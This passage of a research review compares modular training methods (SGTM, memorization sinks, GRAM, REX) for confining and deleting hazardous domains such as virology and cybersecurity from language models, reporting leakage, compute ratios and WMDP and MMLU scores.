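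A model with a ratio of 0.7% knows more than 0.7% of the Spanish it saw, because the first million tokens of a language teach a model far more than the hundredth million. Even 965,000 tokens are enough to learn common words. The researchers skipped the vocabulary adjustment in this part of the study to keep the comparison between model sizes simple, so damage from the deletion may make leakage look smaller than it is.

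The researchers also introduced the label errors at random, so the hidden Spanish resembled the labelled Spanish in every respect, which makes absorption as easy as possible. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous protocol inside an otherwise harmless document, and the module may never have trained on anything similar. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic blind spots and uses the latter in its experiments, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, those experiments route updates into adapters on a finished model and don't concern pretraining.

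### Where the updates go

Shilov and colleagues checked whether absorption happens by measuring gradients in a model trained with perfect labels. They fed the model new English and Spanish stories with all masks off. For each story, they computed the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights, separately for the module and the core.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the core, and English stories did the opposite. The module also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. Both results are expected under absorption. In the core, though, gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. If only size mattered, the core should have learned a good deal from unlabelled Spanish, and the leakage figures suggest that it didn't. The researchers think the direction of the gradients may explain this, but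 they didn't measure it. Roland and colleagues found that their GRAM models also forgot more than filtered ones when half the labels were missing. They too offer absorption as the probable cause and say that it still needs direct investigation.

### Does leakage fall as models grow?

Shilov and colleagues repeated the leakage measurements on models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Larger models leaked less at every share of hidden Spanish. The module had a single head and 64 neurons per layer in every model, so the drop in leakage wasn't due to larger modules. The module's share of the neurons fell from 12.5% in the smallest model to about 3% in the largest.

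The trend is encouraging, and it matters because filtering seems to become more demanding with scale. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean that a filter for a larger dataset has to be more accurate. But the test covered only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the largest Llama-3 model has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Leakage didn't rise within that range, but results from four sizes and one pair of languages can't establish whether it would keep falling in larger models or level off, or whether the extra parameters or the extra text caused the decline. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM at up to 5 billion parameters, but with complete labels, so their results don't extend this curve.

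A falling leakage ratio doesn't guarantee less leaked knowledge, because leakage is measured in tokens and larger models learn more from each token. A frontier model's training data may also contain far more missed text in total.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Language is unusually easy to separate. As a harder test, the same team trained a model of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled each article, assigning 3.7% of the tokens to biology. In each layer, the module again had one head and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. It totaled about 4.2 million parameters, less than 2% of the model.

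Labels for whole articles already contain many errors, so the researchers added no artificial ones. For example, an article on a disease counts as medicine, however much biology it explains. They therefore compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labeled biology, while the strict one also removed those labeled medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the ones filtered out.

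Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the team converted them into compute, using a baseline model trained normally on all the data. A model's compute ratio is the fraction of the baseline's training it took to reach the same loss, so the baseline's ratio is 1. The goal is a low ratio on biology and a high ratio elsewhere.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
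|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM, module deleted | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

SGTM forgot slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the related sciences. At any retain loss, it also had a higher forget loss than either filter. This fits with absorption. Medical articles had no biology label, so they could update the whole network, and the module apparently took up much of their biology while the core learned the medicine. The core learned both with the weak filter and neither with the strict one.

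A high forget loss could also come from a model that is worse overall, or from a few biological terms with extremely low probabilities. The team found that the loss had risen across biology tokens generally. In a fine-tuning test, the model also took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model. A second experiment, with military history and warfare as the target domain, showed a similar pattern.

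On general topics, SGTM's loss in performance was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. For a frontier developer that is a lot of money, though far less than a second pretraining run. The filtered models did better than the baseline on these topics, so the gap between SGTM and filtering is wider than 5%. These conversions to compute look rough. Replacing 3.7% of the text gives the weak-filter model only about 4% more of everything else to learn from, yet its compute ratio rose by 10%. A difference of a few points may therefore come as much from the conversion as from the method.

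The loss in related subjects is more serious. A ratio of 0.62 means that the public model performs only as well in medicine, chemistry and environmental science as a baseline little more than halfway through its training. Some loss is unavoidable, as the weak filter's 0.93 shows, but SGTM's is considerably larger.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) later used the same Wikipedia set-up to train six models, which used SGTM for between none and all of their training steps and kept the module in place. The more steps used SGTM, the further apart the models' internal representations of biology and of unrelated topics became. Medicine, chemistry and environment also moved away from the unrelated topics, about a quarter to a third as far as biology did, although training had treated these two groups identically. Wybitul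 and colleagues suspect absorption, because the medicine, chemistry and environment articles contain unlabelled biology. Wybitul also worked on the original gradient routing paper, so this isn't a fully independent check.

All of these results are measured in prediction loss, because the models were too small to score meaningfully on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. Wikipedia biology stood in for hazardous text, and it probably made up a larger share of the training data than hazardous text would. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

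### The complete model suffers too

Modular training is supposed to produce two models, one without the module and one with it. The model with the module performed poorly on biology. With the settings that gave the results above, its compute ratio was only 0.15, meaning that it performed about as well on biology as the baseline did after 15% of its training. This isn't surprising, because biology articles could update less than 2% of its parameters. But it means that a vaccine laboratory with full access would get a model that is weak in biology, the subject the laboratory needs.

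Shilov and colleagues tried to fix this by loosening the restrictions. They gave the module 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLP output matrices as well. The complete model's ratio on biology rose to 0.70, with almost no loss on other topics. After deletion the ratio was 0.12, compared with about 0.05 for the filtered models. Loosening the restrictions therefore makes the full model more competent in biology but removal less thorough. They describe these findings as early and didn't report how long the looser version resists fine-tuning, which matters because its core has learned some biology directly.

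This weakens the most obvious case for SGTM. If a developer wants only a public model and has good labels, filtering is simpler and does better on general topics. SGTM's default settings are most attractive when labels are poor and nobody needs the full version of the model. Jin and colleagues have since applied the same kind of masking to the experts of an already trained mixture-of-experts model, which has the knowledge before masking begins.

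### Isolating single documents

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) report two problems with gradient routing, which they found while studying text that models memorise word for word. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 others. The repeated stories could update only one group of MLP neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining neurons. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, because most of its neurons gained nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the group also made predictions on new stories worse, and the harm grew as training went on. The neurons had always run together, so the rest had adapted to the group's output.

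This co-adaptation probably also explains why performance on general text fell so sharply in the virology test by Cloud and colleagues. SGTM addresses the problem by regularly training the core without the module and by letting unlabelled text update every part of the network. The criticism therefore applies mainly to strict routing that does not train the core on its own.

Ghosal and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't block gradients. In their small model, 70% of the MLP neurons run on every text. The other 30% are "sinks", and each text activates its own fixed selection of them. Grammar and common plots recur in all the stories, so the shared neurons keep relearning them. A story's exact wording recurs only when that story does, so updates from other stories gradually erase it from the shared neurons. The wording persists in the story's sinks because they run less often.

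In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks removed some but not all of the memorisation, closing at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. General ability didn't suffer, as the models predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong selection of sinks, but worked much less well at 50%.

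*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended this to whole sources of text, with models called NULLs. The main model had a billion parameters and trained on Wikipedia, with each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100, picked by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. Two articles shared only one or two sinks on average, but each sink served about 75,000 articles, so the model didn't need a separate module for each article.

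To test removal, the team replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article and compared the result with a model trained without the original article. They asked fill-in-the-blank questions and counted a fact as known if the model rated the right answer more probable than plausible wrong ones. Facts that appeared only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts that other articles also contained remained, as in the model trained without the article. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. NULLs matched an ordinary model on four general benchmarks, within the margin of error. When the team made the pool smaller, so that articles shared more sinks, slightly more knowledge leaked into the shared neurons.

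Keeping whatever several sources share is a problem when the goal is to withhold a dangerous field. Basic virology appears in thousands of papers, and if each paper had its own sinks, the shared neurons would learn it and keep it even after all those papers were removed. A developer would have to treat the whole field as one source. The team similarly treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source, alongside 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks off, the model's loss on the books and its answers to questions about them matched those of a model that had never seen the books. The developer would also have to define the field's boundary before training, since NULLs can't yet remove a source that wasn't defined in advance.

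Switching off an article's sinks is enough when a company runs the model on its own servers, but if the weights are open, anyone who has the article's title can work out which sinks to switch back on. A developer who publishes the model would have to set those neurons to zero permanently, but other sources use them too. The team mentions permanent deletion, but its experiments only switched sinks on and off.

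## Modules that can be kept or deleted one at a time

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) gives each target domain its own neurons. A developer can therefore permanently delete the virology module without damaging the cybersecurity module. This isn't possible with NULLs, because the sinks are shared. Roland and colleagues at AE Studio developed GRAM together with Anthropic. They drew mostly on existing ideas, using separate neurons for each domain, as in DEMix, and updates that depend on the text's label, as in SGTM. Each of GRAM's four modules can be kept or deleted, which yields 16 versions of a model, compared with two for SGTM. A vaccine laboratory could get the core plus virology, a security company the core plus cybersecurity, and the public the core alone.

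### How the modules train

GRAM widens every MLP layer of an ordinary transformer. The core's large MLP gets several small neighbours, one for each target domain, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

E₁ is the core's MLP and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 when its part is on and 0 when it is off, and m₁ is always 1. The label on the text determines the other mᵢ during training, and the developer sets them afterwards. The network has no router to choose between modules. The core also includes attention, the token embeddings and everything else outside the modules.

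Training runs in batches, groups of text that the model processes before an update, and each batch has one label. On general text, the core predicts and learns as usual. Some of the time, one module picked at random runs and learns alongside it, so that the core works well whether or not a module is on. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time. Three settings control all this:

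| Setting | What it controls | Value for children's stories | Value for research papers and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often training draws on a target domain, relative to its share of the data | 1 | 3 (4 for Lisp code) |
| Auxiliary spread | Probability that the core also learns from a target-domain batch | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | Probability that a random module runs on a general batch | 0.5 | 0.2 |

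A weight can keep changing even on a batch where its gradient is switched off, because AdamW, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes here, moves each weight according to a running average of its recent gradients. GRAM avoids this, as SGTM did, by giving the core and each module a separate copy of AdamW, which runs only when that part should learn.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report compute ratios, as in SGTM's Wikipedia test, because each further drop in loss takes more training than the last. To calculate them, they record the loss of the baseline, again a model trained on all the data, about 100 times per domain during its training. They then fit a curve to those points,

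L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^−α

where s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that differ between domains. Solving for s gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A / ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio compares the tested model's loss with the baseline's own final loss on this scale:

compute ratio = s(model's loss) / s(baseline's final loss)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 8, α is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. Its final loss is 8 · 20,000^−0.1, or about 2.97. Another model has a loss of 3.2, about 8% higher, after its module is deleted. The baseline reached 3.2 after (8 / 3.2)^10 steps, or about 9,540, so the compute ratio is 9,540 / 20,000 ≈ 0.48, and the other model's loss matches that of a baseline trained for about half as long.

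A ratio of 0.48 means that the model predicts the domain's text as well as a baseline that is almost halfway through its training and has trained on almost half of that text. It doesn't mean that the model kept 48% of the domain knowledge. Zero isn't a realistic goal, even for a filtered model, because models learn a lot from general text that helps them predict virology papers, such as English grammar.

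### Children's stories

The first experiment used SimpleStories, about 2 million short stories that a language model wrote on 48 topics. The team chose the first four topics in alphabetical order as target domains: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. It trained a GRAM model with 26 million parameters. The core had 1,856 neurons per layer and each module had 192, so the core and one module together were as wide as the baseline's MLP. For comparison, the team trained five filtered models, one on only the other 44 topics and four on those 44 plus a different target topic each.

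With all four modules deleted, GRAM's ratio on every target topic was within 0.03 of the filtered model's, according to figures Roland and colleagues published alongside the paper. Both models scored well below the baseline on deadlines (0.61 for GRAM, 0.64 for filtering) but only slightly below it on bygone eras (0.90 for both), presumably because they could learn most of what they needed from the other stories. GRAM's average ratios across the five profiles were 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep and 0.77 on deleted ones. The averages for filtering were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78.

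The models' stories show the difference. In one prompt, a character wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

DEMix did very badly on the same data, with ratios of 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep. Without a shared MLP, four of its five experts had to learn the basics of language from very little text.

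Adding more modules did little harm. Roland and colleagues raised the number of target topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and 0.9 on kept topics. On deleted topics it rose modestly, within a range of about 0.65 to 0.74. They expected some increase because each module had less text to learn from.

The team also used the stories to test the core robustness setting with little compute. When modules never ran on general text, the core scored 0.98 on its own but 0.87 with a module on. When a module always ran, the core came to depend on it and scored only 0.79 on its own. Probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8 gave about 0.93 with or without a module on. As with SGTM, the core has to train often enough without the modules.

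### Research papers and code

The target domains in the second experiment were closer to what a developer might want to withhold. They were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private codebase. Each domain supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code in other languages and general scientific papers. The team included the general papers so that a model without the modules would still be trained on the format of scientific papers, and the comparison would reflect knowledge of the subject.

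The models had 800 million parameters, and each GRAM module had a tenth as many neurons as the core's MLP. GRAM's main rival was LoRA. For this, the team trained a core on general data only, froze it, and then trained one adapter per domain, with as many parameters as a GRAM module. Roland and colleagues averaged the results over five profiles, the core alone and the core with each single domain:

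| Method | General text | Kept domains | Deleted domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| LoRA on a filtered core | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering with only one training run. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on target text as uncertain as possible. It scored even lower on deleted domains (0.46), but a little fine-tuning undid most of that.

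Filtering's ratio of 0.82 on kept domains is surprising, since those models had trained on the relevant papers. The likely cause is a detail of the training code. Large batches don't fit in a computer's memory, so the computer processes them in pieces and adds up the gradients before each update. Each update to the baseline combined pieces from different kinds of text, while each update to the other models of this size used only one kind. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, using one kind of text per update was enough on its own to lower an ordinary model's ratio on the target domains from 1 to 0.76. The team compensated for this in GRAM by drawing on the target domains three or four times as often. GRAM's lead over filtering on kept domains is therefore weak evidence that a model learns a subject better with modules than with ordinary training.

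Results also varied widely between the deleted domains. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. A core without the cybersecurity module thus predicts security papers as well as a baseline three-quarters of the way through training. Little of this ability can be leakage from the papers, because LoRA's core never trained on them and still scored 0.72. Most of it must come from the general data. The team removed Lisp from the code used to train the core, but it labelled the other domains by where the papers came from and doesn't describe removing web pages on the same subjects. The experiment therefore tests whether a developer can remove what a collection of papers adds to the general data. To withhold cybersecurity as a field, a developer would also have to label the relevant web pages and code.

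Where deletion did have an effect, it mainly worsened the model's predictions of specialist terms, as intended. Roland and colleagues coloured individual words in sample sentences by how much worse the model predicted them. The affected terms included "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes and "fission" in one about atomic nuclei, while predictions of ordinary words barely changed.

### What the core learned from the target domains

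GRAM did not keep the target domains away from the core. With the auxiliary spread at 0.5, the core learned from half of all target-domain batches. Training also drew on virology three times as often as its share of the data, so the core's weights received updates from roughly

40 million × 3 × 0.5 = 60 million

virology tokens, counting repeats. The weights of an ordinary model that read the same papers once would have received updates from 40 million. For Lisp, the core's figure was about 80 million. The main text of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for the public, describes a stricter procedure in which the general weights are frozen on such text and only the module may learn.

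GRAM's ratio on deleted domains was only 0.01 above filtering's, although these numbers might suggest that containment would fail. Absorption is one possible explanation, since the virology module is on whenever the core processes virology papers. Ghosal and colleagues describe another in NULLs, whose shared neurons gradually lose source-specific knowledge as they train on other text. In GRAM, that other text would be the general data, which made up about 97% of training even after the extra sampling. The GRAM experiments didn't test either explanation directly.

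Updating the core has a cost all the same. In the children's stories, the team varied the auxiliary spread while holding core robustness at 0.5:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Kept topics | Deleted topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core never learns from target topics) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 (core always learns from them) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

The more the core learned from target topics, the better the complete model performed, but the less knowledge was removed by deleting a module. The same tradeoff appeared in SGTM, whose complete model was weak in biology. GRAM's compromise works better for trusted users, but the developer has to give up the strict separation that would make containment certain.

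Unlike FlexOlmo and LoRA, GRAM doesn't freeze its core, so a developer can only test whether the core has learned virology. The core alone predicts virology about as badly as a filtered model does. This is good evidence, but average loss might miss knowledge that the core acquired with the module on and can't use without it. Fine-tuning is a better way to look for such knowledge, and in a short test it recovered slightly more from GRAM than from filtered models.

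### LoRA and separate branches

LoRA's results weaken the case for GRAM when only the core is released. The two methods nearly tied at 800 million parameters, and LoRA's public version is a model trained on filtered data, which avoids the question of what the core may have learned.

Roland and colleagues also tested full fine-tuned branches. For each domain, they made a complete copy of a core trained on general data and fine-tuned all its weights. On children's stories, the branches scored 1.03 on kept topics, better than any other method, but 0.87 on general stories, compared with 0.94 for GRAM and 0.84 for LoRA. All three had the same total training budget, so steps spent on adapters or branches left fewer for the core. In the larger experiment, where the target domains were a much smaller part of the data, the branches did about as well as GRAM and LoRA. However, a developer would have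 to store and run five complete models.

The architecture of the removable part seems to matter little. At 100 million parameters, the team trained GRAM with adapters instead of its small MLPs, and fine-tuned small MLPs instead of adapters on a frozen core. The results hardly changed in either case. The differences between the two methods came from whether the core and the removable parts were trained together or one after the other.

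Roland and colleagues point out that the conditions may have favoured LoRA, because each domain was small and training lasted for a single pass. Earlier work suggests that adapters fall behind when they have more to learn. Their largest run showed little sign of this. At 5 billion parameters, each domain had about 250 million tokens, six times as many as before, and LoRA still reached a ratio of 1.05 on virology.

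Roland and colleagues made a stronger claim in an earlier conference abstract, writing that the method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. At that time GRAM was called GR-MoE and had been tested only up to 2 billion parameters. In the later paper, the two methods perform comparably in the main test, and the paper bases its claim of an advantage for GRAM on two further experiments.

### Switching on several modules

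In one of these experiments, the team switched on all four modules at once. GRAM had never trained in this state, since at most one module ran on any labelled batch. Roland and colleagues compared the result with the profile that kept only virology:

| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
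| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 (deleted) | 0.95 | 0.72 (deleted) | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 (deleted) | 0.96 | 0.60 (deleted) | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 (deleted) | 0.84 | 0.10 (deleted) | 0.84 |

With all its adapters on, LoRA lost about a fifth of its ratio on general text and on virology. Adding the cybersecurity adapter to the others raised its ratio on security papers only from 0.72 to 0.79, so a user with access to all the adapters would gain little from that one. GRAM lost much less. Its ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text and from 0.99 to 0.95 on virology, so the paper's statement that combining modules does no harm is slightly overstated. However, with three training runs per method, the error ranges overlap, so some of that drop may be chance.

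Roland and colleagues cannot clearly explain why GRAM's modules combine better. One difference is that GRAM's core keeps learning as different modules are added and removed, whereas LoRA's core is already frozen when the first adapter starts training. If that is the reason, how robust the core is should affect how well modules combine, which would be easy to check.

The published results also cover only six of the 16 profiles: the core alone, each module alone, and all four modules together. The other ten, with two or three modules on, are untested. Performance held up with all four modules on, so a collapse with two would be surprising, but a developer would want to test each profile before giving it to anyone.

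A module can also be partly on. When the team multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on the module's domain rose smoothly with that number, while general performance stayed flat. A company that runs the model on its own servers could use this to give some customers partial access. LoRA adapters also allow this.

### When half the labels are missing

The other experiment that distinguished GRAM from LoRA used models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half of their training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so their cores learned from whatever virology it contained. GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules on unlabelled text. For this experiment, the team also had to shrink the modules to 1.25% of the baseline MLP's width and the core to 95%, so that their combined width matched the baseline's.

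With every module deleted, GRAM's forget compute ratio averaged 0.60 across the four deleted domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99.

The 0.85 is a bad result for filtering. Removing half of a domain's text left a model almost as good at the domain as one that had read all of it. With complete labels, a filtered model of the same size had a ratio of about 0.50, though that figure averages only three of the four domains. By this rough comparison, GRAM avoided about 70% of the damage from the missing labels:

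(0.85 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.50) ≈ 0.7

The team suggests that absorption is the cause. The result extends SGTM's findings from Spanish stories and Wikipedia to several technical subjects at once. I think it is the best argument for GRAM over LoRA, because no developer will have complete labels for trillions of tokens. But the team dropped labels at random, as SGTM's did, and this favours absorption. It also tested only the core, so nobody knows how well the complete model would serve trusted users after such training. The complete model may be weak, as SGTM's was, because the modules had only an eighth of their usual width.

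### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

For the third experiment, the team trained models of seven sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a proportion that earlier research found to make good use of compute. The target domains always made up about 1% of the data. These are the results that Roland and colleagues give for the profile with only virology kept, at five of the seven sizes:

| Parameters | Deleted domains: filtering | Deleted domains: GRAM | Deleted domains: LoRA | Virology: filtering | Virology: GRAM | Virology: LoRA |
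|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.652 | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.900 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.931 | 0.956 | 0.932 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.951 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.415 | 0.962 | 1.018 | 0.972 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.410 | 1.006 | 1.506 | 1.048 |

On deleted domains, the gap between GRAM and filtering shrank from 0.04 in the smallest model to almost nothing in the largest. On general text, the gap was at most about 0.03 at every size. The shrinking gap on deleted domains is encouraging for containment, given how much target-domain text the core learned from. However, the two largest sizes had only one training run per method, so there is no estimate of how much their results would vary by chance.

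GRAM's 1.506 on virology at 5 billion parameters doesn't fit the rest of the series. It would mean that GRAM knew virology as well as a baseline trained for half as long again. Roland and colleagues trace the figure to the training code. At this size, GRAM switched to updates that mix different kinds of text, as the baseline's always had. The switch helped the modules a great deal. In a comparison at 200 million parameters, it raised GRAM's ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on deleted ones. But the 5-billion-parameter run still drew on the target domains three or four times as often, to compensate for a problem that the switch had already fixed. The team thinks the right setting would have put GRAM close to filtering and LoRA. The 1.506 is best ignored, and GRAM's other figures at this size come from a different training procedure than those for smaller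 models.

Roland and colleagues suggest that the ratios on deleted domains fall because the baseline changes. Most of what a small baseline learns from a virology paper is general language, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A large baseline has already mastered general language and learns more of the virology, so a model trained without those papers falls further behind it. For filtering, better removal can't explain the falling ratios, since a filtered model never reads the removed text.

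Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the deleted domains in absolute terms, even as they fall further behind the baseline. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters corresponds to a baseline that has read about 105 million tokens from each domain. The complete 800-million-parameter baseline read only 40 million and was a smaller network. Because misuse depends on what a model can do rather than how far it trails a better one, a developer would have to test every new core for dangerous capability, however closely its compute ratio follows that of filtering.

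### From a text predictor to a released model

All of these results measure prediction loss. Loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but none of the experiments tested whether a model could answer a virologist's question or find a flaw in a program. A core that predicts security papers as well as a baseline model does three-quarters of the way through its training might be useless to a hacker, or might already be good enough.

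The models were also trained only to predict text. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning, which would turn such a model into an assistant, as an unsolved problem for GRAM. A conversation about vaccines, for example, has no obvious label, and if training on it updates the core, the core may learn some of what pretraining kept in the module. GRAM would also need a way to route practice exercises like those that improved GLM-5.3's hacking.

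No company is known to have deployed a GRAM model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that modular training may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The paper warns that using GRAM in production would take significant engineering work and add complexity that developers may not want. The trouble with mixed updates at 5 billion parameters is one example of what can go wrong.

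GRAM also has to start from random weights. Jin and colleagues point out that it steers knowledge into modules as the model first learns it, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model in which that knowledge has already spread.

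## Moving knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

GRAM and SGTM confine knowledge to a module during pretraining. Relocation starts with a finished model, so the developer has to build up the knowledge in a new module and remove it from the rest of the network. The removal can fail even if the new module learns the knowledge.

Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory attempted both with REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), published in October 2026. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, whose MLP layers already consist of separate experts. The relocation itself took at most 273 million tokens of training, compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

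### How REX fills the new experts

The method begins with a search for the experts on which dangerous text depends most. The researchers ran target-domain text and general text through the finished model, counted how often the router selected each expert, and ranked the experts in each layer by

Δᵢ = fᵢ(target) − fᵢ(general)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens for which the router picks expert i. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert A runs on 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general tokens, while expert B runs on 12% and 1%. A is busier, but its Δ is only 0.02, against 0.11 for B. A copy of A would contain little that is specific to biology.

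In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the highest Δ, along with their rows in the router's matrix, and adds a little random noise to the copies. The original experts stay in the model, but REX scales them down by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7. At full strength they would compete with the copies for the same tokens, and zeroing them would do too much damage.

A short training phase follows, with attention, the embeddings and any always-active expert frozen. Target-domain text updates only the router and the new experts, while general text updates only the router and the original experts. The router can't select the new experts on general text. This gradient masking closely resembles SGTM's. Jin and colleagues expect the dangerous knowledge in the original experts to fade as those experts train only on general text.

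Extra penalties teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. If z is the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, most of the models trained with penalties proportional to

max(0, 0.75 − z) on target-domain text

max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

Training adds a further penalty when a new expert's score on general text comes too close to the cutoff for selection, because nothing blocks the new experts once the model is in use. Training raised z on biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity, where the researchers had much less text, z rose from 15–22% to 35–47%.

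The developer then deletes the new experts and their router rows. Since some of the knowledge stays behind, REX adds a cleanup with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an existing post-hoc unlearning method. RMU takes each token's vector h at one early layer and minimises

‖h(target) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(general) − h₀(general)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction, h₀ is the vector before the cleanup, and c and α are constants. Vectors from biology text drift toward a meaningless point, while vectors from other text stay where they were. The cleanup changes only MLP weights in three early layers.

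To make an assistant, the developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the complete model, and then deletes those experts again from the public copy. Authorised users get the version that keeps them. The developer could instead give these users the original model, which it still owns, so the advantage of this method is that one fine-tuning run produces both versions.

### Scores before and after deletion

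Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (26 billion) and Intern-S2, a model for scientific work. They ran it twice on each model, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. They used the text collections that accompany the WMDP test as target data and educational web pages as general data. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model and domain | Original model | New experts in place | New experts deleted | Deleted, then RMU | RMU alone on the original |
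|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 81.8 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 30.9 |

With the cleanup, every model scores within 9 points of guessing, but deletion accounts for the smaller part of the drop. After deletion alone, the models kept 65% to 84% of their above-chance accuracy on biology and 56% to 90% on cybersecurity. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 48.4 points on biology for Qwen3.5, compares the cleaned model with its new experts (80.8) and without them (32.4). Before the cleanup, the same deletion lowered the score by 18.9 points.

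Still, deleting the new experts from Intern-S2 lowered its biology score more than deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts. The model scored 64.3 without the new experts, compared with an average of 78.9 over five random deletions.

The cleaned public versions lost little general ability outside the neighbouring subjects, which are either ten subjects in biology and health or four in computer science. The next table compares these versions with the original models on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

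| Model and domain | All of MMLU | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 82.4 → 77.2 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 85.0 → 81.0 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 74.3 → 68.7 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 82.4 → 80.7 | 81.8 → 58.5 | 82.5 → 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 85.0 → 84.1 | 87.4 → 72.1 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
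| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 74.3 → 71.9 | 69.7 → 47.3 | 74.5 → 72.7 |

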